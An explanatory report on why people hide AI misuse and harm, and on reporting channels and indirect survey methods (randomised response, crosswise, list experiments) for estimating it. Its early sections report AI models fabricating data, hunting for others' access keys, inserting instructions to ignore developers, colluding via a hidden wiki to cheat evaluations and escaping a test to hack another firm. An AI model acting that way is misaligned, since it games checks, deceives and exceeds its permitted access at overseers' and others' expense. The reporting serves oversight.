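# Eliciting honest reports of AI misuse and harm from people who fear the consequences

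## What labs and regulators need to hear, and why people hold it back

AI companies monitor their own systems, but they learn about much of what goes wrong with AI only if users or employees tell them. Regulators see even less, and they also depend on the companies to report problems. Users, employees and companies may all face consequences for reporting. Survey researchers have long dealt with respondents who fear the consequences of answering honestly, and airlines and hospitals have run reporting systems for staff who fear the consequences of admitting a mistake. AI companies and legislators are now setting up their own surveys, reporting systems and whistleblower channels, and the people they need to hear from have the same fears.

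An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or somebody used one to cause it. A near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Usage varies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries, uses "incident" for both.

### What people know and what they fear

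A user may come to harm while breaking a chatbot's rules, for example by persuading it to answer after it has refused. The company may have a log of the conversation, but it does not know what happened afterward, and the user cannot report that without admitting to breaking the rules. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), anyone who breaks or circumvents the rules may lose access or face other penalties.

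The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death shows other users that a company may use a breach of its terms as a defence. Raine, a Californian sixteen-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025, and his family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT drove him to it. In its reply that November, the company listed rules it said he had broken. According to Gizmodo, these included using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for purposes of self-harm and bypassing its safety measures. Futurism quotes OpenAI's argument that his "misuse, unauthorized use" and the like caused or contributed to the harm, and adds that the company's lawyers demanded a list of the people at his funeral, along with the eulogies. OpenAI says that ChatGPT did not cause the death and directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).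 The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

Some users also have reason to worry about the police. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Teenagers may worry more about their parents. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) describes notices sent to parents with linked accounts when their child has violated the company's rules on violence. Both measures respond to what people type into the chatbot, not to what they write in a survey or complaint form. But a user deciding whether to describe their own conduct can hardly be sure that the company keeps survey answers and complaints separate from these measures.

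People hide their AI use out of embarrassment even when they have done no harm. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, asked 180 chatbot users whether they had ever hidden their use from others, and 112 said they had. In a follow-up experiment with 300 users, 16% intended to conceal their use even if asked directly when the task was a general information search, compared with 54% for tasks such as school work, academic writing and social messages. The difference between tasks was mainly due to the judgement people expected from others, while personality and demographic background made no significant difference. These results concern intentions about mostly ordinary use, so they can't be used to estimate how many people would deny misuse or harm. They do suggest that people's willingness to disclose depends on whom they are telling, since the 112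 told strangers running a paid online survey what they had hidden from people around them.

An engineer who reads a test's records, by contrast, may be one of very few people to have seen the test go wrong. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises six cases of unexpected model behaviour that OpenAI published in September 2026. They include behaviour that few outsiders could have found. One model searched public code repositories for other people's access keys and, when it could not get the earnings data it needed, made the data up. Another, when summarising its own work, added instructions to ignore developers' messages. Models in supposedly separate training samples passed each other answers through an internal software repository.

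An engineer who speaks up risks being fired and, because AI companies pay staff partly in shares, losing those that have not yet vested. The engineer may also fear getting a bad reputation in a small field. In a case from earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) spent about two months using a largely dormant German wiki as a message board, where they swapped tips on cheating in the company's evaluations. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about this for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Some weeks later the company fired three safety researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers say they were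 punished for speaking out or for working with outsiders, while OpenAI says they were fired over their handling of sensitive information.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the procedure that accompanied the six cases. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and Fried and Sabin note that an employee who wants a case disclosed and is overruled may take it to senior leadership. This helps an engineer whose manager is slow or sceptical much more than one who is afraid of the leadership.

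A company deciding whether to tell a regulator about an incident has the logs, its own investigation results and a fair idea of who was harmed, while the regulator may have none of this. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, takes this imbalance as its starting point. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists getting the government enough information on serious incidents among the remaining tasks.

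The duty to report is narrower than one might expect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. It is unclear whether European rules required OpenAI to report the wiki incident. Nolan writes that the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, may have applied. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the deadlines in the EU code OpenAI had signed do not cover this kind of event. OpenAI did file a report in Brussels, though the European Commission would not say when it arrived.

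When the law leaves disclosure up to a company, the company has reasons to wait. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, mentions a subpoena from California's attorney general and a Federal Trade Commission investigation, both about two weeks after OpenAI published its six cases. The publication may not have caused either, but other companies deciding whether to disclose will have noticed the timing.

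Lawsuits are the other fear. In June 2025 OpenAI found activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and suspended it without telling the police. Eight months later, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the account's user killed two family members at home and then six people at a nearby secondary school. Victims and families filed seven suits in April 2026, others affected by the shooting filed thirty more in September, and the province also sued. OpenAI maintains that the conversations did not meet its internal threshold for referral to the police. In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the Korean lawyer 정 (2026) concludes from the case that a company that screens conversations for danger may carry more liability than one that does not screen them.

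### What a count of reports measures

Suppose that, despite all this, reports come in, and somebody counts them. The count is the product of how often events happen, how often anyone notices them, and how willing those who notice are to report:

reports = events × share noticed × share of noticed events that somebody reports

Suppose 1,000 events happen in a year, and people notice half of them and report one in ten of those they notice. That gives 50 reports. If a new hotline doubles people's willingness to report, to one in five, the count rises to 100 even though the harm is unchanged. Missing a real increase in harm is more dangerous. If the number of events doubles to 2,000 while a dismissal frightens people into reporting only one in twenty, the count is still 50, and a manager watching the chart sees no sign of the increase.

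The arithmetic assumes each event produces at most one report and no report is false. Real systems receive duplicates, which someone has to match up before counting.

Noticing and reporting can fail separately. Stan (2026) reports in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that no monitoring system caught the incident and that two outside researchers found about 15,000 edits by searching the open web. But OpenAI already knew and had not disclosed it, so better detection would not have added the incident to any public count. The argument about Tumbler Ridge concerns noticing. If looking for problems creates liability, a cautious company may look less, and its count will fall even if the number of problems does not.

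Researchers can sometimes estimate how many events go unreported. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. That share is the fraction of collisions noticed multiplied by the fraction of those reported, so both fractions must be at least 91%, and the number of reports is close to the number of collisions. In the example of 1,000 events, the share is 5%. OpenAI gave no baseline for its 200-odd police referrals, as Rijo observes, so a reader cannot tell whether a higher number next quarter would mean more dangerous users, better detection or a lower threshold for calling the police.

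A survey avoids part of the difficulty because the researcher approaches people instead of waiting for them to come forward. Surveys usually aim to estimate prevalence, the share of a group that has done or suffered something. Sampling error is the difference between the sample's figure and the whole group's that arises only from chance in who was sampled. A larger sample reduces this error but not sensitivity bias, the error that comes from respondents' fear of sanction or wish to look good. If 20% of users have misused a chatbot and half of them deny it, a random survey of 1,000 users will give about 10%, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points. Surveying 100,000 users cuts the margin to 0.2 points, but the estimate stays near 10%, half the true figure.

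### Anonymity, confidentiality and plausible deniability

Designers can offer several kinds of protection to reduce fear, but they often promise one and deliver another. This could happen, for example, to an engineer who saw a colleague delete a failed safety test from a report.

Anonymity means that not even the recipient can tell who made the report. The engineer fills in a web form that does not ask for a name or record the device or login. However, if only four people had access to the test, the details of the report may still identify the engineer. The recipient also cannot ask further questions unless the form gives the engineer a way to return and answer them.

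Confidentiality means that the recipient knows who reported and promises not to reveal it. If the engineer reports confidentially to an ombudsman, the ombudsman can ask which test it was, look for the deleted file and return with more questions. The engineer's protection depends on the ombudsman being willing and able to keep the promise. A court may order disclosure, new management may not honor old promises, and files can leak.

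Plausible deniability means that a recorded answer does not prove what the person did, saw or said. For example, a company might ask its staff, in a survey with names attached, whether they have seen anyone delete a failed test. Before answering, each employee tosses a coin out of the company's sight, says "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answers honestly on tails. An engineer's "yes" then does not prove that the engineer saw a deletion, because about half of the colleagues who saw none also said "yes". This protection does not depend on keeping the answers secret, because a thief or a prosecutor who gets the file learns no more than the company did. The company can still estimate how many employees have seen a deletion, because it knows the odds of the coin toss. This is the idea behind the family of techniques known as indirect questions.

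A person reporting misuse can use anonymity to hide their identity or deniability to hide what they know. Under confidentiality, the recipient still learns both, so an engineer who distrusts the recipient gains little from it.

### Counting, fixing and holding to account

Which protection to offer depends on what the report is for. A company may want to learn how common a problem is, such as whether 1% or 20% of its engineers have seen failed tests disappear. It may want to fix a particular failure, which requires finding the test, the model version and the gap in the procedure. Or someone, often a regulator or a court, may want to hold a person or company to account.

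| | Counting a problem | Fixing a particular failure | Holding someone to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Works, though one person may report twice | Works if the report has enough detail to act on | Yields a lead but no witness |
| Confidentiality | Works with people who trust the promise | Works well, since the recipient can ask questions | Works until the case needs the reporter's name |
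| Plausible deniability | Works well | Fails, because no answer points to an event | Fails, because no answer proves anything |

A survey that conceals individual answers can still measure how common a problem is. If the coin survey indicates that about a tenth of 1,000 engineers have seen a deletion, the company knows the problem is common and can change its rules for everyone. It still doesn't know which tests to run again. It could find out by asking for dates and file names, but that would remove the protection that led the engineers to answer. A percentage is of little use anyway for a rare and serious event like the wiki, which the public needed one person to describe, with a link.

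Reporters take on the most when their report is meant to hold someone accountable. The accused is entitled to answer the charge, so someone has to make it and defend it, and the accused will examine that person's own conduct, as OpenAI examined Adam Raine's. A method that makes every answer deniable protects the accused as much as the witness.

These purposes also conflict. Wei and Heim distinguish learning from accountability and find that few systems serve both, because the two goals often require opposite designs. People will not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them for what they disclose. A company that disciplines staff based on its safety survey should expect better results in the next survey, whether or not anything has improved. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems, such as a voluntary one like those aviation uses to collect reports of near-misses, and a channel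 through which citizens' reports can lead to regulatory audits. People can then report to the voluntary system without fearing a fine, provided they believe the two systems will stay separate.

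## Writing survey questions that conceal each person's answer

The coin-toss survey of engineers uses a simple kind of indirect question. Survey researchers have devised several others, which differ in what respondents have to do, how much an answer reveals and how many people the survey needs.

For all of these methods, suppose a chatbot company wants to know how many of its users could truthfully agree with the statement "I have used a chatbot to deceive someone for money". It surveys 2,000 randomly chosen users, and the true prevalence is 5%. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, and the usual margin of error is about twice as large.

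### Warner's randomised response

The oldest design comes from Stanley Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965). An interviewer hands the respondent a spinner that points to one of two groups, with odds the interviewer knows. The respondent spins it out of sight and reveals only whether it points to their own group. Users at home could do the same with two coins. The survey shows them two statements:

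- A. I have used a chatbot to deceive someone for money.
- B. I have never used a chatbot to deceive someone for money.

Users toss the coins and keep the result to themselves. On two heads they respond to B, and otherwise to A, with "yes" if the statement is true of them and "no" if it is false. Two heads come up a quarter of the time, so the probability p of facing the sensitive statement is 0.75. If q is the true prevalence, the expected share of "yes" answers, L, is

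L = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The first term covers users who have deceived someone and face A, and the second covers everyone else who faces B. The company knows p and can count the "yes" answers, so it can work backwards to the prevalence:

estimate of q = (L + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If 550 of the 2,000 users answer "yes", L is 0.275 and the estimate is (0.275 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 5%.

The same 550 answers show what the privacy costs. If no user had ever deceived anyone, about 500 would still say "yes", because they faced B. The company is therefore looking for 50 extra answers in a count that chance alone typically moves by about 20. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

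variance = L(1 − L) / (n(2p − 1)²)

where n is the number of respondents. In the example the standard error comes to 2.0 points, four times that of the direct question. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample, the company would need about 34,000 users to match the precision of 2,000 honest direct answers.

Warner's own example looks much cheaper, with 400 respondents doing the work of 100. The difference is that Warner assumed a prevalence of 50%. *Randomized Response Techniques* (2023), a review of the field, splits the variance into two parts:

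variance = q(1 − q)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

The first part of the variance is the ordinary sampling error of a direct question, and the second is the noise from the coins. The noise is the same at any prevalence, but the sampling error is small when the behaviour is rare. At a prevalence of 5%, the coins account for 94% of the variance. This makes it harder to study serious misuse, which is hopefully rare.

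The estimate can be negative. If 480 users say "yes", the formula gives −2%. If the true prevalence is 1%, about three in ten surveys of this size would produce a negative estimate.

This method assumes that people follow the instructions, and even small departures can greatly distort the estimate. If one user in ten ignores the coins and always says "no", the expected estimate falls from 5% to −0.5%. If one in ten answers at random instead, it rises to 9.5%. Users should also use their own coins, because with a virtual coin on the company's survey page, they would have to trust the company not to record how it landed.

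### Forced answers and unrelated questions

Both of Warner's statements are about fraud, and the second is awkward to deny. Later designs use the same coins differently.

In the forced-response design, the survey shows only the sensitive statement. Each user tosses two coins, then answers "yes" after two heads, "no" after two tails, and truthfully after one of each. This design is easier to explain, but innocent users who toss two heads have to answer "yes" to a statement about fraud, and some will not want to.

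The unrelated-question design avoids this by giving those users a harmless question. If the two coins match, the user answers "Was your mother born in the first half of the year?", and if they differ, the user responds to the sensitive statement. If h is the share of people who would say "yes" to the harmless question, then

L = pq + (1 − p)h

and the estimate of q is (L − (1 − p)h) / p. Here p and h are both one half. The company has to know h, or else split the sample into two groups that face the sensitive statement with different probabilities. That gives it two equations, from which it can work out both q and h.

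With these settings, all three designs produce 27.5% "yes" answers and a standard error of 2.0 points, because in each of them a user who has deceived someone says "yes" with probability 0.75 and any other user with probability 0.25. *Two New Nonrandomized Response Models for Surveys on Sensitive Topics* (Quatember, 2024) shows that designs of this family are equally accurate whenever they protect "yes" and "no" answers to the same degree. If everyone cooperates, a variant that gives a more precise estimate from the same sample must therefore protect answers less.

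*A fine balance* (Cerri, Davis and colleagues, 2021), a review for conservation researchers who ask about poaching, includes a sample instruction card for the forced-response method. People who roll a one say "yes", people who roll a six say "no" and everyone else tells the truth. Using this card in the chatbot survey would cut the standard error to 1.3 points, but a user who has deceived someone would then be five times as likely as another user to say "yes", compared with three times under the coins.

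People who are afraid may say "no" regardless of the instructions. Reiber (2021), in *Enhancing the Applicability of Randomized Response Techniques*, notes an argument that this is rational, since a "no" always makes guilt look less likely than a "yes" does. Reiber's remedy is to give two random groups different odds of facing the sensitive question. If everyone follows the instructions, the two groups' "yes" rates should differ by a predictable amount, and any departure from that amount shows how many people always say "no". Since nobody knows what those people have done, the method gives a range for the prevalence. The low end is the prevalence if none of them has the sensitive trait, and the high end is the prevalence if all of them do. The method also needs more respondents, and a test of it on partner violence used about 3,000.

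### The crosswise model

The crosswise model needs no coins. The user reads two statements:

- A. I have used a chatbot to deceive someone for money.
- B. My mother was born in January, February or March.

The user then ticks either "both are true or neither is true" or "exactly one is true", so nobody responds to statement A by itself.

About a quarter of mothers were born in those three months. A user who has deceived someone ticks "exactly one" if their mother was born in the other nine months, so the probability of that answer is about 0.75. Any other user ticks it if their mother was born in those three months, so the probability is about 0.25. If p now stands for the share of mothers born outside the three months, the expected share of "exactly one" answers is again pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Warner's estimator and variance apply unchanged, and the standard error is again 2.0 points.

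The design works well online and is now common. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2021), in *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*, reviewed 45 studies that used it. Birthdays served as the harmless item in 35 of them, and 22 set its rate at 25%. They count it as an advantage that neither answer is obviously the safe one, since someone with the sensitive trait could give either. But one answer is still more incriminating than the other. In the example, 14% of users who tick "exactly one" have deceived someone, compared with under 2% of those who tick the other box, and a careful user could work this out.

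The harmless item has to be unrelated to the sensitive one, and the rate assumed for it has to match the actual rate among the people surveyed. If 27% of the users' mothers were born in those months rather than the assumed 25%, the expected estimate would be 8.6% instead of 5%.

The recipient must also be unable to look up the answer to the harmless item. If the statement were about the user's own birthday, a company with that date on file could work out whether the user had deceived anyone. Quatember therefore advises against specifying whose birthday to use. The survey can ask respondents to think of anyone whose birthday they know and keep the choice to themselves.

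### What an answer gives away

The value of p determines how well the design protects respondents and how precise the estimate is. At p = 1, Warner's design is a direct question, and at p = 0.5 the answers contain no information. The figures below are for 2,000 users and a true prevalence of 5%.

| p | Chance that a user who says "yes" has deceived someone | Standard error | Privacy parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
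| 0.6 | 7% | 5.5 points | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 14% | 2.0 points | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 32% | 1.0 points | 2.20 |
| 1 (direct question) | 100% | 0.5 points | No limit |

The privacy parameter comes from local differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists use for the same purpose. "Local" means that the noise enters before the answer leaves the person, so the recipient never holds the true answer. A procedure meets the standard with parameter ε if changing the truth about a person can make any given answer at most e^ε times as likely. Under Warner's design and the crosswise model, the probability of an answer is p for one kind of person and 1 − p for the other, so for any p above one half

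ε = ln(p / (1 − p))

Quatember's own measure of protection, (1 − p)/p, is the same ratio upside down.

The ratio p/(1 − p) also limits how far an answer can shift anyone's suspicions, whatever they knew beforehand. At p = 0.75, a "yes" triples the odds that a user has deceived someone. An observer who knows only that 5% of users have done so would raise their estimate for that user from 5% to 14%. An investigator who already put the chance at 50% would raise it to 75%. A "yes" proves nothing by itself, but it can strengthen other evidence, so a survey that promises users an answer "cannot be held against you" would overstate the protection.

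Repeating the question weakens the protection if people toss fresh coins each time. If a company surveys the same named users every quarter, two "yes" answers make the odds that a user has done what the question describes nine times higher, raising the probability from 5% to 32%. Under the crosswise model, a user who thinks of the same birthday each time, and whose conduct hasn't changed, will give the same answer and reveal nothing more.

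The one-coin survey of engineers has no finite privacy parameter. Everyone who tosses heads says "yes", so only an engineer who saw no deletion can truthfully say "no". This doesn't expose anyone who saw a deletion, but it makes "no" a completely safe answer, so a nervous engineer may say "no" whatever the coin shows.

### The list experiment

A list experiment hides the sensitive item among harmless ones. The company divides the sample at random, and half the users see this:

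- I have used a chatbot to plan a trip.
- I have used a chatbot in more than one language.
- I have paid for a chatbot with my own money.
- I have used a chatbot to write a computer program.

The survey asks how many of the statements are true of them, but not which. The other half see the same list with "I have used a chatbot to deceive someone for money" added. The estimate is the difference in means:

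estimate of q = average count with the sensitive item − average count without it

If the averages are 1.85 and 1.80, the estimate is 5%.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reports results from a survey on vote buying after Kenya's 2007 election. The 622 people whose list had four harmless items said that an average of 1.73 items applied to them. The average was 1.93 among the 653 people whose list also included receiving money from a party or politician. The difference implies that about 20% received money.

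Twelve people in the longer-list group answered "five", which revealed to the interviewer that they took money, since every item on the list applied to them. Someone who notices this may answer "four" instead, which makes the estimate too low. Answering "none" also reveals a person's answer to every item, but on a list about misuse it shows only that they have done nothing wrong. Designers try to make both answers unlikely by mixing common items with rare ones.

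*Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) sets out two assumptions. People must count the sensitive item truthfully, which they may not do when every item applies to them and the total would reveal it. Adding the sensitive item must also leave their count of the other items unchanged. The *Supplementary Materials* by Blair, Coppock and Moor describe two ways this second assumption can fail. Some people judge items against one another, so a new item changes how they see the rest. Others may lower their whole count to distance themselves from the sensitive item. For example, a user who has planned trips with a chatbot might still answer "none" to a list that includes both trip planning and fraud.

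If adding an item to the list doesn't change how people answer the other items, it can only raise a person's count by one or leave it the same. So if noticeably more people answer "one or fewer" with the longer list than with the shorter one, that assumption is probably false. Blair and Imai provide a statistical test based on this idea, though a survey can pass it even when the assumption is false.

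The method's main drawback is its imprecision. Only half the sample sees the sensitive item, and the harmless items add noise to their answers. With two groups of equal size, Blair and colleagues give the variance as

variance = (q(1 − q) + 4V + 4C) / (n − 1)

where V is the variance of the harmless count and C is its covariance with the sensitive item. Across the earlier experiments they collected, V averaged 0.75 and C averaged 0.025. With those values, 2,000 users and a prevalence of 5%, the standard error is 4.0 points. An estimate of 5% would then be compatible with anything from zero to about 13%. To match the direct question's precision, the company would need more than 130,000 users.

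Three changes to the design can make list estimates more precise. Giving everyone two lists with different harmless items, and putting the sensitive item on one of them, cuts the variance by about half and lowers the standard error to 2.8 points. Designers can also choose harmless items that rarely apply to the same person, such as using a chatbot mostly at work and using it mostly at home, so that the counts vary less. Blair and colleagues estimate that choosing items carefully reduces the variance by 40% to 55%. Finally, designers can ask everyone directly first and use the list only for those who deny the behaviour. In the applications Blair and colleagues cite, this reduced the variance by 12% to 50%.

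### When concealment is worth its cost

A direct question gives a precise estimate that may be wrong, while an indirect question gives a noisy one that should be right on average if people cooperate. To compare them, statisticians combine the two kinds of error:

total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose half of the users who have deceived someone would deny it if asked directly. The direct question would then give about 2.5% on average instead of 5%, with a total error of 2.5 points. The error would be 2.0 points for Warner's design and the crosswise model if everyone followed the instructions, and 4.0 points for the list experiment even if nobody lied. For a sample of this size, Warner's design is more accurate than the direct question once about two in five of the users who have deceived someone would deny it when asked directly. For a single-list experiment, the threshold is about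 four in five.

Blair and colleagues made the same comparison for a prevalence of 50%. According to the corrected figures in *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment is the better choice only if the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 respondents, or 3.9 points with 2,000. If 5% of users have engaged in a behaviour, a direct question cannot understate its prevalence by more than five points, so a list experiment on rare misuse with 1,000 users is hard to justify.

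Larger samples strengthen the case for concealing answers, because they reduce noise but not bias. With 20,000 users, the standard error falls to 0.6 points for Warner's design and 1.3 for the list experiment, while the direct question is still off by 2.5. A company with millions of users can survey that many people, but at a laboratory with 300 engineers, even Warner's design would have a standard error of more than five points. Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, found surprisingly few real applications of randomised response. They offer free software and methods for calculating the necessary sample size, and it makes sense to do that calculation before writing the question.

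A company that only needs to know whether prevalence is above some threshold can survey somewhat fewer people by stopping early. It sets a maximum sample size and a critical number of "yes" answers, then stops as soon as it reaches that number or can no longer reach it. Reiber describes a street survey in Stuttgart that used this method to test whether people exaggerate how often they vote. The plan allowed for up to 204 people with a direct question and 549 with an unrelated-question design, and stopping early reduced these numbers by 12% and 21%, respectively.

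These comparisons assume that people answer indirect questions truthfully, which validation studies have put to the test.

### Asking about other people

A simpler approach is to ask people about their peers. The survey might ask users how many of the five people whose chatbot use they know best have used a chatbot to deceive someone for money. The company adds up the answers and divides by the number of people described. Nobody has to toss a coin or confess, and 2,000 respondents provide information on up to 10,000 people. If those people were all different and unconnected, the standard error would be about 0.2 percentage points. In practice it will be larger, because some respondents will describe the same people and friends tend to behave alike.

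The method assumes that people know what their peers have done and that those peers are typical of users in general. Neither is likely for fraud, which people hide from their friends too. If the true rate is 5% but respondents know about only two in five deceptions, the estimate will be 2%, and surveying more people will not correct it. People with many friends will also appear in more answers than people with few. Researchers using the nominative technique, which Cerri and colleagues list among the established methods, try to correct for this overlap by asking how many others know about each person's behaviour. They can then give less weight to someone whom several respondents may be describing.

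Questions about peers suit conduct that other people can see, such as engineers deleting failed tests in a shared system. But they don't conceal the answer, so an engineer who reports that one colleague did this admits knowing about it. In a team of four, the answer may also identify the colleague.

### Choosing a design

The standard errors below are for 2,000 users and a true prevalence of 5%. The coin designs and the crosswise model use the settings described above, which give them equal protection.

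| Design | Standard error | What has to be true | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.5 points | People tell the truth | Small samples, or conduct that few would deny |
| Warner's randomised response | 2.0 points | People follow the coins and trust that nobody sees them | Interviews where someone can explain the procedure |
| Forced response | 2.0 points | As for Warner's design, and innocent people accept a forced "yes" | Respondents who need short instructions |
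| Unrelated question | 2.0 points | As for Warner's design, and the harmless question's rate is known | Respondents who would refuse a forced "yes" |
| Crosswise model | 2.0 points | People follow the instructions; the harmless item's rate is known, and the recipient cannot look up anyone's answer to it | Large online surveys |
| List experiment | 4.0 points (2.8 with two lists) | The added item leaves other answers unchanged, and few people are at the top or bottom of the list | Very large samples, where coins or paired statements would confuse people |
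| Peer question | 0.2 points at best | People know what their peers did, and the peers are typical | Small samples and conduct that others can see |

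## Judging whether indirect questions give truer answers

Researchers usually test an indirect question by asking it of one group and asking another group directly. If the indirect question gives a higher figure for something shameful, they conclude that some people lied when asked directly. Research on hidden AI use mostly relies on this inference, but a higher figure can also come from people who misread the question.

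### Students who cheat with AI

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023. A control group of 457 saw four harmless statements, such as having sat on the class management board, and reported how many they agreed with. Another 467 saw the same list plus "You had cheated in assignments or tests by using the ChatGPT". The averages were 1.821 and 2.058, and the difference between them gives an estimated cheating rate of 23.7%. When the researchers asked the control group directly, 9.6% admitted cheating.

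The gap of 14 percentage points has a standard error of 7, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to 28 points. The students did have reason to lie, because their schools sent the survey through internal systems and warn students every semester that cheating can lead to expulsion.

A third group saw a list that included a statement about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in future. The estimate from this list was 21.6%, close to the 22.5% of the control group who admitted the intention directly. Students hid only past cheating, which the university could punish. This suggests that they feared punishment, since shame alone would probably have made them hide their intentions too.

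The sample is too small to support firm conclusions about subgroups. Nguyen and Goto estimate that about 33% of women in the later years had cheated, 43 percentage points more than women in the first two years. That implies an impossible rate of about −10% for women in the first two years.

Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, adapted the design for British undergraduates on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In August 2024, a control group of 616 saw six harmless statements, and 640 others saw the same six plus one about having used AI to cheat on an assessment in the past year. The estimated prevalence from the list was 21.9%, with a standard error of 6.5 points. Only 8.9% said "yes" to a direct question.

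However, the direct question also let students answer that they had used AI but did not know if it was cheating, and another 9.4% chose this. Students with the longer list had to either count the statement as true or leave it out. If all the unsure students had counted it, the list would have given about 18% without anyone lying. The remaining gap of under four points is well within the sampling error.

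They had reason to be unsure. One student who had AI turn research notes into first drafts called this cheating, while another who had ChatGPT write essay plans said it was not. Concealing people's answers does not make them interpret the question the same way.

A much larger American study produced a lower figure. Igor Chirikov and colleagues surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 research universities in spring 2024 and published the results in *Science* in May 2026. They used an indirect method and found that at least 9% of students who used AI had cheated with it, according to Kapoor, who interviewed Chirikov for the University of California. Newton's list gives 26% for AI users at about the same time, with a standard error of 7 points. Chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large, so the populations or the questions probably differed too. Chirikov calls the American figure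 conservative because students had to recognise that what they did was against the rules.

Smaller surveys can do little to settle whether indirect questions give truer answers. Reiter, Joerling and colleagues (2025), in *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks*, used randomised response to ask 498 European students about unauthorised AI use in exams. Bazer (2025), in *Unveiling the Use of AI Tools for Written Assignments among Students*, registered two list experiments with a target of 600 students in the Philippines. With the designs and settings from the chatbot survey, samples of these sizes would give standard errors of about 4 and 7 points respectively.

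### What students say about their peers

In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) anonymously surveyed 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI themselves, while the figure for their peers was about 90%. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, the researchers reasoned that the two figures should be about equal because respondents and their peers belong to the same population.

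The gap could come from under-reporting, overestimation or both. The Hechinger Report points out that students hear others talk about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops, and that students often overestimate how much their peers drink. If the true figure were 75%, for example, a fifth of users would have denied using AI, and students would have overestimated their peers' use by 15 points.

The wording alone could create a gap. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of respondents believed that the average student uses AI. This is the share of respondents who hold a belief, not an estimate of how many students use AI. If 60% of students used it and everybody knew this, they could all truthfully say that the average student uses AI, and the figure would be 100%. Asking "Out of 100 students here, how many use AI?" avoids the problem.

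To find out what caused the gap, the researchers described it to 98 undergraduates in a second survey. Most attributed it to shame and the fear of seeming incompetent. This is good evidence that AI use carries a stigma, but students who misjudge how many of their peers use AI may also misjudge why the figures differ. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas acknowledges that nobody has checked the answers against actual use, but still puts the true figure at about 90%, partly from seeing ChatGPT on laptops throughout the classroom.

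Albers, Strauß and colleagues (2026), in *Are they just delegating?*, found signs that people really do overestimate others' AI use. They asked 236 German university teachers and students how often they used AI for six academic tasks, and offered bonuses for predicting the other group's average answer. Both groups guessed higher than the averages reported. Since the bonus depended on what the other group would report, anyone who expected under-reporting had reason to guess lower. Without usage logs, though, the researchers can't rule out that under-reporting explains some of the gap.

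At work, people may have the opposite reason to lie. Imas notes that employees whose company encourages AI may claim to use it more than they do. But *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of AI skills in the workplace, cites surveys in which 53% of employees did not disclose their use to their employer. Those employees told a survey what they had not told their employer, so a direct question from an outsider was enough for some of them.

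None of these studies asked people whether they had used AI to harm someone. A student who cheats risks failing a course or being expelled, while a user who commits fraud may go to prison. The share of cheating students who deny it is therefore a poor guide to the share of users who would deny committing fraud if they had done so.

### How random answers inflate an estimate

A false positive is someone a survey wrongly counts as having done something. A few careless respondents can produce many false positives.

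Take the crosswise survey of chatbot users, and suppose that nobody has ever used a chatbot to deceive someone for money. Users who follow the instructions then tick "exactly one" with probability 0.25. But 10% of users skip the instructions and tick a box at random, and half of those tick "exactly one". The expected share of "exactly one" answers is

L = 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.275

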